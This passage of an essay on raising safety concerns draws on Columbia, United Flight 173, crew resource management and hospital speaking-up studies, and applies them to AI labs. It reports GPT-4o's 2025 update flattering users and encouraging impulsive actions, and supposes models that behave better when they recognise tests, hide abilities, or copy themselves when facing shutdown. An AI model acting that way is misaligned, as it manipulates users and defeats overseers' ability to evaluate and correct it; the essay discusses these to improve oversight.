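Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam at least 21 inches long hit the underside of the shuttle Columbia's left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, about 82 seconds after launch (NASA, 2013). No camera had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three separate requests by engineers and managers for images of the shuttle in orbit, which the military might have been able to supply.

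NASA asked the military to prepare to take images, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None knew of one, but she didn't ask the engineers analysing the strike. In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), she said she had never received a formal request. That may be literally true, because the engineers had sent their requests through colleagues and the engineering department rather than up the mission's chain of command.

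A manager at the shuttle contractor United Space Alliance told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what this phrase meant, most of them shrugged. To get the images, they had to show how bad the damage was, which they couldn't do without the images. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who had sent one of the requests, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding its readers of the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

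The engineers' findings came to seem more certain as they moved up to managers. The engineers had estimated the damage with a mathematical model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris Boeing had used to calibrate it. They concluded that their limited analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain it was. The manager who summarised this for Ham's team an hour later showed none of their charts, and nobody there asked a technical question. Columbia broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

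Normalisation also contributed to this accident. Foam had struck shuttles before, and after a strike in October 2002 managers declined, for the first time, to classify foam loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly. Ham privately called the official reasoning for continuing to fly "lousy". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that most of her questions about the new strike were about the next launch, which a serious foam problem would have delayed.

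Managers also set unequal standards of proof. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it. People who wanted a closer look had to justify it, but those who were satisfied often didn't have to.

According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some. This is a serious argument, since a check is useless if no result would change what anyone does. Before the Board finished its work, Tim Furniss reported that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. But managers need to look properly for a remedy before they cancel a check on these grounds.

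### The model that felt slightly off

The people who tested an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 had little more than an impression to go on, whereas Thiokol's engineers had photographs and Rocha had a video of the strike. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly seeking human approval. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew when it decided to release the update.

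| Evidence before the release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version | People often like flattery |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They had no measurement, and some worried more about tone and style |
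| Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance | Under way | It wasn't yet part of the release process |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns alone, but released it because of the signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

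The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the fault that worried the testers would itself have made users happy. Suppose the testers' doubts made it 20% likely that the update was too flattering. Suppose also that users would prefer a flattering version 90% of the time, and an ordinary improvement 60% of the time. After a favourable trial, the chance that the update was too flattering is

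(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

Given these invented figures, the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. A measurement should outweigh a worry only if the result would have been different had the worry been right.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too eager to validate users. According to three employees, the team also set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, staff had identified the problem as sycophancy but had not measured it, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

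OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

These are the right promises, but outsiders can't easily check whether a tester's impression has stopped a launch since. The version OpenAI restored had also been sycophantic, though less conspicuously, and the company kept it partly for its gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5 replaced that version in August 2025, and outside experts found the new model safer for users in distress. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the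 end of the year.

### When a check pays for itself

A lab can't investigate every odd feeling, so it needs a way to decide which ones are worth some work. One way is to compare the cost of a check with the harm that it would prevent on average:

expected saving = p × H × d,

where p is the chance that the worry is right, H is the cost of the harm, and d is the chance that the check catches the problem in time. Take a worry with a 2% chance of being right about a harm that would cost 500 units, say thousands of dollars. If a check catches the problem 60% of the time, the expected saving is 0.02 × 500 × 0.6 = 6. If the check costs 4, it is worth doing, although the worry is almost certainly wrong.

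The break-even chance is 4 / (500 × 0.6), or about 1.3%, so people only need a rough idea of whether the chance is above or below that figure. Instead of "Can you quantify it?", the question Boisjoly was asked, someone could ask whether the chance is more like one in 1,000 or one in 20.

Suppose that staff raise 50 such worries in a year. The checks cost 200 units and save 300 on average, a net gain of 100. On average, one worry turns out to be right, and the people who raised the other 49 look wrong. In any given year, the chance that all 50 worries are wrong is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The chance that the checks catch nothing, either because there was nothing to find or because they missed it, is (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or 55%. A lab with a sensible policy will therefore spend 200 units without catching a problem in more than half of years.

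Raising the worry is much less worthwhile for the person who raises it than for the lab. A check will confirm her worry only 1.2% of the time. If she loses one unit of reputation whenever a check finds nothing, a confirmed worry would have to gain her more than 82 units (0.988 / 0.012) to make speaking up worthwhile. Few employers give that much credit. A person who thinks only of her career will therefore keep quiet about such worries, even though the lab should want to hear them.

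Her manager's interests may also differ from the lab's. Suppose the check takes time from his schedule, but only a tenth of the harm would fall on him. He expects to save 0.6 and lose 4 by running the check, so he turns it down. A lab could correct this without needing anyone to be braver. It could pay for checks from a central budget and judge people on whether a worry was reasonable when they raised it.

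### Reasons to raise fewer worries

We remember Challenger, Columbia and GPT-4o because they ended badly, so a reader who learns only about these cases will overestimate how often a hunch is right. Testers must sometimes feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it, but nobody writes an investigation of those releases.

The calculation also left out the cost of false alarms. Suppose the check wrongly finds a problem in 5% of the cases where there is none. Out of 1,000 worries, 20 are right and the check catches 12 of them, but it also raises 49 false alarms, so about four alarms in five are false. If each false alarm costs more than about 41 units in delay, the policy loses money. People who answer many false alarms also get careless, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the share of real problems that reviewers catch fell from 60% to 40%, the expected saving would drop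 to 4 and the check would only break even.

Some worries are stated so loosely that no result could count against them. If a researcher says that a model is hiding its abilities, and treats every clean test as proof of how well it hides them, her colleagues can't do anything useful with the claim. The claim is also unfair to them, because they can never show that they have addressed it.

Critics make a related complaint about estimates of human extinction, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. They call such numbers unscientific because the event has never happened, so there are no similar cases to count and no way to tell whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Multiplying the probability by the size of the harm makes the problem worse, because anyone could justify any check by imagining a large enough disaster. For a harm of 500 million units, the formula justifies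 a 4-unit check at a probability of about one in 75 million.

The objection is sound for launch checks, and the formula partly answers it. If no available check could detect the problem, d is 0 and so is the expected saving, however terrible the harm. A worry about extinction belongs in a launch review when somebody can connect it to something people can examine, such as whether this model tries to copy itself when it expects to be shut down. The broader worry isn't foolish, but it belongs in a discussion about whether to build such models at all, or which tests researchers should invent next, and a lab should have a place for that discussion.

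### Writing a worry down

A usable worry has four parts: how the harm would happen, how likely it seems, what evidence would change the person's mind, and the easiest test that could provide some of that evidence. The entries below are invented. The first is what a GPT-4o tester might have written.

| Part | "It felt slightly off" | "It behaves better when we test it" |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | We now reward answers that users like, and users like praise | The model has learned to recognise the style of our test questions |
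| Probability | About 20% | Somewhere between 2% and 10% |
| What would change my mind | The new version criticises bad ideas as often as the old one does | It behaves the same when we disguise the tests |
| Cheapest test | Give both versions 100 bad business plans and count the objections (half a day) | Rewrite 200 test questions to look like ordinary requests (two days) |

A researcher may believe that she needs two weeks and a share of the computing cluster to test a worry before she can raise it. She can ask for two days instead. Even if the shorter test proves nothing, she can use the result to decide whether to request the two weeks. If she also says what evidence would change her mind, her colleagues won't have to deal with the worry indefinitely.

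The format could do harm if a lab required people to complete it before raising a worry. Detert and Edmondson found that people already assume they need solid data before they speak up, and a form with four compulsory boxes would reinforce that assumption. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was off may not have known why, since OpenAI worked out the mechanism only after the release. "I don't know" should be an acceptable entry in any box, and a colleague with more technical knowledge can help to fill in the rest. Nobody seems to have tested whether a format like this leads people to raise more worries or make better decisions.

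Stating a worry clearly is not enough if nobody with authority examines it. Rocha's request for images had three of the four parts. He described the possible damage, wrote that the outcome might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked for photographs that would narrow the range. He gave no probability, but nobody who cancelled the request had asked his team for one.

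## Teaching people to challenge: what cockpits developed and hospitals copied

Rodney Rocha knew what he wanted to say about Columbia's wing but never sent his strongest email. By then, airlines had spent two decades teaching junior crew members what to do when the person in charge doesn't take in a warning. Hospitals copied the training, and an AI lab could easily do the same, because buying a course is simpler than finding a better manager. The evidence that such courses work is weaker than their popularity suggests.

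### The fuel on Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 lowered the landing gear on their way into Portland, Oregon, and felt an unusual thump. The lights that should have confirmed the wheels were locked didn't all come on. The captain circled near the airport while the crew checked the gear and flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. About an hour later the plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people aboard.

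The crew could have predicted almost to the minute when the fuel would run out. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page on the accident, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the plane had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when the delay began and burned about 220 pounds a minute. That is enough for 60 minutes, and the last engine failed 61 minutes after the captain first told controllers about the landing gear.

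The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the cockpit conversation in *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The first officer, who was second in command, asked several times how much fuel they had. When the captain planned for another fifteen minutes in the air, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel here". Later, when the plane was about five nautical miles from the airport, he reported that they had "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said "Okay" and began discussing what to do if the landing gear collapsed.

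The captain had heard the fuel figure, because he repeated it to the controllers a few minutes later. But nobody worked out that it meant about 14 minutes of flying. When the first engine failed, the captain asked "Why?" twice before the first officer told him it was fuel.

The flight engineer also seemed surprised, so it is unclear whether he was hinting at the danger in his earlier remarks or just giving updates without realizing how bad things were. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, and added that the other two had either not fully grasped the danger or not managed to communicate it. The FAA notes that the captain had far more flying experience than either of them, which may have made them more likely to rely on his judgement.

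### Training the whole crew

The NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach other crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started its programme in 1981. Other airlines followed, and the training, now called crew resource management (CRM), eventually became a legal requirement. It teaches crew members to communicate, share monitoring and challenge one another.

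CRM keeps the captain in command, and blurred authority has its own dangers. In December 1990 a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway in Detroit, where a Boeing 727 struck it during take-off. The NTSB cited a "virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots as part of the cause.

FAA guidance from 1993 divides CRM into three parts: a classroom introduction, regular simulator practice with video feedback, and reinforcement by instructors and managers in daily work. Airlines can't safely skip the last two. Research by NASA and the FAA found that attitudes improved after the introduction but tended to return to their old level without effective refresher training.

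### Which errors went unchallenged

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions, including Flight 173. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and in 53 of the 70, the missed or unchallenged error was one that the NTSB had named as a cause.

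The last column below is calculated from the NTSB's counts.

| Type of original error | Errors | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as a missed checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All others | 30 | 4 | 13% |

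Crews fail to challenge bad decisions much more often than missed procedures. The NTSB suggests that a first officer may worry that questioning a decision will look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas a switch in the wrong position is not a matter of opinion.

Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were omissions, where the captain should have acted and didn't. An omission is hard to challenge because nothing happens at any particular moment to prompt an objection. The first officer can always wait a few more seconds, hoping the captain will act. Many decisions that would worry people in an AI lab are also omissions, such as not repeating a doubtful test or not pausing a run.

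The study has two large limits. The NTSB couldn't tell whether a crew member had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet, so the 70 failures can't all be counted as silence. And because every flight in the study went wrong, the table can't show how often crews normally catch each kind of error. Authority can't explain all of the failures either, because ten of them were by captains, who outranked everyone they failed to correct. First officers accounted for 54 and flight engineers for six.

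### Four ways to challenge

In an assertive statement, the speaker gets the person's attention, says that she is worried, gives the facts, proposes an action and asks for agreement. On Flight 173 the engineer could have said, "Captain, I'm worried about the fuel. We have 3,000 pounds, which is 14 minutes. We should land now. Do you agree?" This tells the captain how long he has to land, and the closing question makes it harder for him to say "Okay" and change the subject.

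Under the two-challenge rule, people who get no adequate answer to a concern raise it again, and if the second attempt also fails, they take stronger action. In a cockpit this can mean taking the controls, since a pilot who ignores two calls may have fallen ill. In a hospital it usually means calling a more senior doctor. With the rule, a junior person doesn't have to decide in the middle of an argument whether she has been rebuffed badly enough to go over somebody's head.

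CUS is a set of three phrases of increasing strength: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". The listener needs to know CUS too, because a surgeon who has never heard of it may treat "I'm uncomfortable" as a remark about the speaker's mood.

PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A probe is a question, an alert is a statement of the danger, a challenge is a request for a different course of action, and an emergency step takes the decision away from the person being challenged. Like CUS, PACE is a form of graded assertiveness, a taught sequence of increasingly direct challenges.

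Starting gently makes it easier for the person speaking up to be wrong, because a probe often gets an answer that settles the matter. But it also takes time, and people can get stuck on the first step. Flight 173's first officer kept asking about the fuel until an engine failed. The obstetricians in the simulations by Taylor and colleagues missed many of their coworkers' hints, so the probe is probably the step most likely to fail. If only a few minutes remain, starting with an assertive statement makes more sense.

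Hospitals also teach people to give reports in a fixed order. *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions to clarify roles* found seven studies of structured communication, several of which used SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). The recommendation matters most for a challenge, because a person can describe a problem well without saying what she wants done.

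### PACE before a training run is extended

Suppose a researcher sees at 2 pm that a model's score on a test of its ability to find software flaws rose overnight from 12% to 41%, and nobody can explain why. At 6 pm the run lead plans to extend the model's training for another two weeks. Repeating the test with new questions takes 90 minutes.

| Step | What she says | When she moves on |
|---|---|---|
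| Probe, 2:00 | "The software-flaw score went from 12% to 41% overnight. Do you know why?" | The lead guesses that it's noise but hasn't checked |
| Alert, 2:15 | "Noise has never moved this test by more than four points. If the jump is real, this model needs tighter security than it has now." | The lead agrees that it's odd and suggests looking at it tomorrow |
| Challenge, 2:30 | "I don't think we should extend the run until we understand this. Please hold the six o'clock start while I repeat the test. I'll have a result by 4:30." | The lead refuses, or hasn't replied by 3:00 |
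| Emergency, 3:00 | "I'm treating this as a safety problem. I'm calling the duty safety manager to ask for a hold, and I'd like you on the call." | The manager orders a hold, or refuses and gives a reason |

She says that a result is unexplained, that it would matter if it were real, and that she can check it before six. She does not claim that the model is dangerous. Because she starts early, the check may take only her afternoon. If she waited until 5:30 to object, the same test would leave an expensive computing cluster idle for at least an hour, and the lead would have a better reason to refuse.

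The times matter as much as the wording. She sets them by working backwards from six o'clock, so she doesn't have to judge in the moment whether she has waited long enough. She can stop at any step if she gets an answer that settles the matter, such as a change to the scoring program that she can verify. An acknowledgement isn't enough, as the "Okay" on Flight 173 showed.

The last step needs the most adapting, because a co-pilot can take the controls but few labs would want to let any researcher halt a shared run alone. Someone else must have that power and be reachable when a concern comes up, and the researcher must already know who that is.

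### Did CRM make flying safer?

Passenger deaths per million boardings on US airlines fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures quoted by the NTSB. CRM spread during the 1980s and may have contributed, but the rate had already fallen by 1979–85, when few crews could have had the training for long. Aircraft, instruments and air traffic control were also changing, so these figures don't show how much CRM contributed, if at all.

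Accidents are also too rare to show reliably whether the training works. The NTSB's 37 cases in 13 years come to fewer than three a year. If CRM prevented a quarter of such accidents and nothing else changed, researchers would need about 75 years of records before the training and another 75 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from chance. Even if CRM halved the number, they would need about 16 years on each side.

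Accidents in which crews didn't use CRM properly continued after airlines began teaching it. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 169 accidents at major airlines between 1983 and 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not correctly used CRM principles. That is a small share, but it doesn't show how many accidents the training prevented. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, cite a separate review of 24 accidents in which crews flew towards the ground without realising it, half of them involving poor monitoring by the crew. Robert Sumwalt, a pilot who later chaired the NTSB, called inadequate monitoring "The Problem that Never Went Away" in the subtitle of his slides, *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*.

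CRM has plausibly contributed to safer flying, but there is better evidence that it changes attitudes, at least for a while, than that it prevents crashes. An AI lab would find it even harder to measure whether such training prevents harm, because it launches a few models a year and the worst harms may never have happened before.

### Two hospital studies that disagree

Hospitals offer better tests, because researchers can train one group of staff, stage a mistake and count who objects. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes two studies that came close to this with anaesthesiologists. In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught residents the two-challenge rule and found that they spoke up more. In 2016, Raemer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, also with a workshop and a simulation, and found no statistically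 significant change in speaking up.

The first result is weaker than it sounds. Pian-Smith and colleagues had told the residents they would have chances to practise speaking up, but their scores were still much lower than the researchers expected. The second result doesn't prove that such workshops are useless, since an experiment can miss a small benefit, but only 25% of Raemer's participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist. In both studies people were least ready to challenge a circulating nurse, who manages the operating room outside the sterile area. That is odd if status alone keeps people quiet. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest the doctors didn't appreciate what the nurse's role involved.

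The review covers 14 interventions in all. The table shows seven others that measured speaking up or something close to it.

| Training | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork lessons for staff who resuscitate newborns (randomised) | Questions, shared information and assertive remarks in a simulation | More than in the untrained group |
| Videos of senior doctors describing their own difficulties as interns | Interns' attitudes, and behaviour with actors playing patients | Better attitudes on one comparison, no significant change in behaviour |
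| Videos of senior staff backing nurses who speak up, then action plans | Nurses' survey scores and lists of their behaviours | Better, with no change in the comparison group |
| Role play, staff huddles and one-to-one meetings in an emergency department | A general score for teamwork climate | Better than in the comparison unit |
| Videos of risky situations, plus tools for speaking up | Staff opinions, and a count of near misses and serious incidents | 78% felt better able to question authority, and the count fell markedly |
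| Video and case studies about reporting medical events | Attitudes and self-reported behaviour | No significant change overall |
| Video scenes of unprofessional conduct | Number of concerns that staff reported | Rose over three years |

The review lists five studies as improving how much people question, challenge, report or speak up, but that count is too high. One of the five, the emergency department study, didn't report speaking up separately from teamwork, and another, the study of event reporting, is also listed among those with mixed results. Okuyama and colleagues found two studies in which interns and residents behaved better after training and three in which more staff felt able to speak. The two reviews probably share some studies, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

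### Thirteen per cent, or one team

A lab could copy the design of a more recent Swiss experiment. Schmutz, Grande and Sax, in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting* (2022), had 20 two-person teams anaesthetise a mannequin twice, each time with a doctor who deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between the two rounds, all the teams learned about hygiene. Eight also discussed what kept them from speaking up and learned a simple way to do it.

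Nobody spoke up in the first round. In the second, the eight trained teams showed 13% more speaking up than the other twelve. The researchers conclude that a short, simple intervention can change behaviour, but the abstract includes neither a significance test nor the denominator for the 13%. The difference could come from a single team, since one in eight is 12.5%. If only one of the 20 teams had spoken up, it would be among the eight trained teams 40% of the time by chance.

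The participants rated their confidence at about 5.5 out of 7 on statements such as "I feel confident that I will speak up in the future", and the training didn't change this. Yet none of them had objected in the first round. A lab that judged a course by asking staff how confident they felt afterwards could therefore get high scores from people who wouldn't speak up.

Another Swiss trial found a similar gap between measures. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* reports that Stutz and colleagues randomly assigned operating room staff to a simulation (54 people) or a video (31). Neither raised psychological safety significantly, but the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up. They also liked their training much better, which may have made their questionnaire answers more favorable.

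### Why the results differ

Some courses gave people words to use and made them practise, some showed films, and some mainly told staff that their seniors would support them. A script can help someone who wants to object and doesn't know how to begin, but it does little for someone who thinks objecting is futile or who hasn't noticed the problem. The accidents the NTSB studied probably involved all three kinds of people.

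The trainees also differed in experience. Interns are still forming their habits, while experienced doctors have had years to learn which colleagues react badly to being challenged. Most courses also train the speaker more than the listener. In *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, staff at a hospital organisation rehearsed speaking up on a compulsory course, but only those who volunteered for the research practised receiving a challenge. The NTSB had wanted captains to practise both giving and receiving challenges.

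A team's circumstances can matter more than what its members learn. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study in which O'Leary held supportive meetings with two new teams drawn from several professions. Psychological safety developed fully in only one, which had a stable core of members and was used to sharing decisions.

Some differences between the studies come from how they measure success. One study in the table counted a fall in recorded near misses as a success, while another counted a rise in reported concerns. Either may be right, but Edmondson's study of drug errors showed why a count can also fall because people have stopped reporting. Watching people in a simulation avoids this problem.

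The instructor's manner may matter as well. In an unpublished dissertation on anaesthesia teams, Dufresne found that teams felt less safe when the person leading the discussion after a simulated emergency made negative judgements or, in the first ten minutes, mixed opinions with questions. A course on speaking up could therefore make people warier if it opens by criticising how they spoke up.

### Practising on planted errors

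The NTSB noticed that in ordinary simulator sessions, the first officer has nothing to challenge if the captain flies well. It proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake, and accepted that this would make the session less realistic and might teach bad habits.

An AI lab could do this with few resources. An instructor could give a team an evaluation report based on test questions that had leaked into the training data, or a plan that drops a required test, and see who objects and how soon. The second exercise is more valuable because the team has to notice that something is missing. The team should know that such exercises happen, but not which document is fake. Nobody should use a planted error in a real launch decision.

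In the accidents the NTSB studied, 53% of the first officers were in their first year in that position, but many airlines gave this kind of practice only at a yearly refresher. In a small survey by a pilots' union, three of eight airlines gave no realistic full-crew simulator session to pilots being promoted to first officer. A lab growing as fast as OpenAI was in 2025 would need to run the exercise in new hires' first weeks.

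### What a challenge needs in order to work

Challenge training relies on a shared standard. Airlines require speed, descent rate and the aircraft's configuration to be within limits at set points during an approach, such as 500 feet above the ground. A first officer can then cite the limit without having to argue that the captain is flying badly. Hospitals use the same idea when a nurse ticks off each step as a doctor inserts a line into a large vein.

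A limit gives a junior person something to cite and makes a failure to act a visible breach, but it doesn't guarantee that people will respect it. The NTSB counted 16 failures to abandon an approach, and in eight of them the approach was already outside the limits.

AI labs have such standards for many concrete errors but few for speculative risks, and they could write more. A rule might forbid extending a run while a change of more than ten points in a dangerous-capability score remains unexplained. The researcher with the 41% score could then cite the rule at two o'clock and skip most of the script. Rules of that kind would not help someone who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises its tests, since the suspicious result is a good score.

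Every challenge also needs to be directed at a particular person. US regulations give the pilot in command direct responsibility for the aircraft and final authority over its operation, so a first officer always knows whom to persuade. In a lab, a research lead or a committee may decide to extend a run, or the run may be extended because everybody follows a schedule that nobody has changed. Someone who posts a warning to a channel with 200 members can't satisfy the two-challenge rule, because she doesn't know whose silence counts as an answer. She should send the warning to one named person and ask for a reply by a set time.

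The person in charge also needs enough attention to listen. In a NASA simulation, captains who were flying the plane took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine than captains whose co-pilot was flying. Similarly, a run lead who is fixing a crashed cluster by hand may be the wrong person to judge an unexplained score until somebody else takes over the repair.

Cockpit scripts suit decisions that take seconds or minutes. The last hours before a run starts, a model ships or a monitor is switched off are close enough to this for PACE to be useful. It fits less well when a disagreement lasts for months. Someone who thinks her company trains models faster than it can make them safe may have already probed, alerted and challenged many times. The emergency step requires a person who can overrule the decision, and if the chief executive made it, there may be nobody inside the company who can.

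## Responding to a concern so that the next person speaks

The person who hears a concern largely decides what happens next, and colleagues draw conclusions from the result. With the invented figures used earlier for the five steps from a problem to a remedy, raising the chance that people speak from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the remedies from 84 to 126 per 1,000 problems. If the chance that people speak stays at 0.6, but the chance of a hearing rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.7, the remedies reach 151. That figure excludes any remedies that follow when people speak up later because an earlier warning led to action.

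### Leaders who ask, and leaders who stay calm

*Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) reports a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller in units where the doctors in charge were more inclusive, meaning that they invited and appreciated other people's contributions.

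In Nembhard and Edmondson's study, only the nurses and therapists rated how inclusive the doctors were, because leaders may think they include people who feel left out. Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. That figure is probably too high, because the nurses and therapists also supplied most of the psychological safety ratings, on the same questionnaire, and fewer than half the staff replied. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that inviting people to speak soon loses its effect if leaders don't respond appreciatively, but they couldn't test this because their questionnaire combined inviting and responding.

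*Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (Edmondson, 2003) studied 16 cardiac surgery teams learning a less invasive technique. According to Psych Safety's summary, teams found it easier to speak up when their leaders explained why the technique was worth the effort and played down differences in power, for example by admitting their own mistakes. This kind of leadership correlated with ease of speaking up at 0.70, but the sample was small, and Edmondson presented her correlations as a test of plausibility rather than proof. The best predictor of success was how well a team communicated with people outside the operating room, such as cardiologists and ward nurses. That matters in a lab where evaluators and the executives who approve a release are on different teams.

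In one of these hospitals, a nurse dropped a vein that the surgeon had just removed for a graft. The mistake was serious because the patient lost a second vein, but the surgeon said nothing and went to get the replacement. Team members repeatedly told the researchers this story and remembered how the surgeon had reacted.

Leaders can also signal openness before anything goes wrong. In a transcript from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, *Three Ways to Create Psychological Safety in Health Care*, Edmondson suggests that a medical director say, "Hey, I may miss something. I need your help."

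Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, compared such openness with transformational leadership, a style that relies on inspiring people, in a restaurant chain. They surveyed 3,149 crew members and followed 223 shift managers for ten months. According to Psych Safety's summary, only openness still predicted speaking up among the shift managers once the researchers accounted for how much each had spoken up before. Openness explained only an additional 6% of the variation in speaking up in the first study and 2% in the second. Detert and Burris suggest that it may matter more where staff, unlike restaurant workers, can't easily take their skills elsewhere. The link was also stronger for shift managers whom their bosses rated highly, so an open manager may mostly be hearing more from favourites.

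Some managers would rather not hear concerns. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) reports two studies that support the idea that managers who doubt their own ability to manage try to limit suggestions from staff, because suggestions threaten their egos. A lab that promotes people for their research may have many such managers. Telling them to be more open probably won't help much if they take each concern as proof that they are failing, so they may need help with managing first.

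### An email to managers at Sandoz

None of these studies establishes whether good leaders make people feel safe or confident teams make their leaders look good. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) addressed this in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* with a randomised experiment at Sandoz, then the generic medicines division of Novartis. Fernández Castro (2025) gives the full results in her doctoral dissertation, *Managing Culture*.

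The researchers randomly assigned 684 teams of office and research staff to three groups in September 2021. Managers in two groups received an email encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, along with a one-page guide and three reminders over six weeks. The instructions in the "needs" guide were to discuss what mattered to each person in the long term, and those in the "tasks" guide were to remove obstacles to people's work. Managers in the control group were told only that a study of meeting habits was under way. The analysis covers the 544 teams (4,349 employees) that had usable surveys before and after. The three groups lost similar shares of their teams.

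The researchers measured team psychological safety by averaging two items, "I feel safe sharing feedback with colleagues" and "Different perspectives are valued in my team", on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the change relative to the control group. Figures in brackets are too small to distinguish from zero.

| | Needs guide | Tasks guide |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | +1.7 | (+0.8) |
| Lowest third for safety at the start | +4.9 | (+1.0) |
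| Middle third | (+0.6) | +2.9 |
| Highest third | (−0.4) | (−0.9) |
| Teams with junior managers | +3.1 | (+1.4) |
| Teams with senior managers | (+0.2) | (−0.2) |
| Feeling free to speak one's mind in the company | (+0.1) | (−1.2) |

The control group averaged about 83, so a gain of 1.7 is small. It would move a typical team from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, or by about a tenth of a point on Edmondson's seven-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.2 to 3.2. The difference between the two guides is too small to show that either works better.

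Teams that started with the lowest psychological safety gained most from the needs guide, and the middle third gained from the tasks guide. Fernández Castro suggests that managers should build a relationship before they turn to tasks, but notes that these comparisons are exploratory. Splitting a sample several ways can produce a pattern by chance. However, *Linking leader inclusiveness to work unit performance*, a study of a large hospital, also found a stronger link between inclusive leaders and psychological safety in units that performed poorly. A lab with little time could start with the teams where psychological safety is lowest.

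It isn't clear why the needs guide worked. Calendar data for 144 teams suggest that one-to-one meetings rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 a month per person, but staff in the guide group didn't report noticeably more talk about personal matters than the control group did. The extra time may have mattered more than what they talked about.

The last row matters most to an AI lab because its survey item, "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences", is the closest to a question about giving an unwelcome warning. Neither guide changed the answers to it. A manager can make it easier to talk within the team without changing what people expect from executives. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone spoke up more. They took one measurement at the end of the six weeks, and Sandoz began spreading the findings across the company in January 2022, so nobody knows how long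 the gain would have lasted.

This is still better evidence than the surveys above, because the guides went to randomly chosen managers. An emailed page and three reminders cost almost nothing, and it would be unreasonable to expect much more from them.

### When somebody speaks and nothing happens

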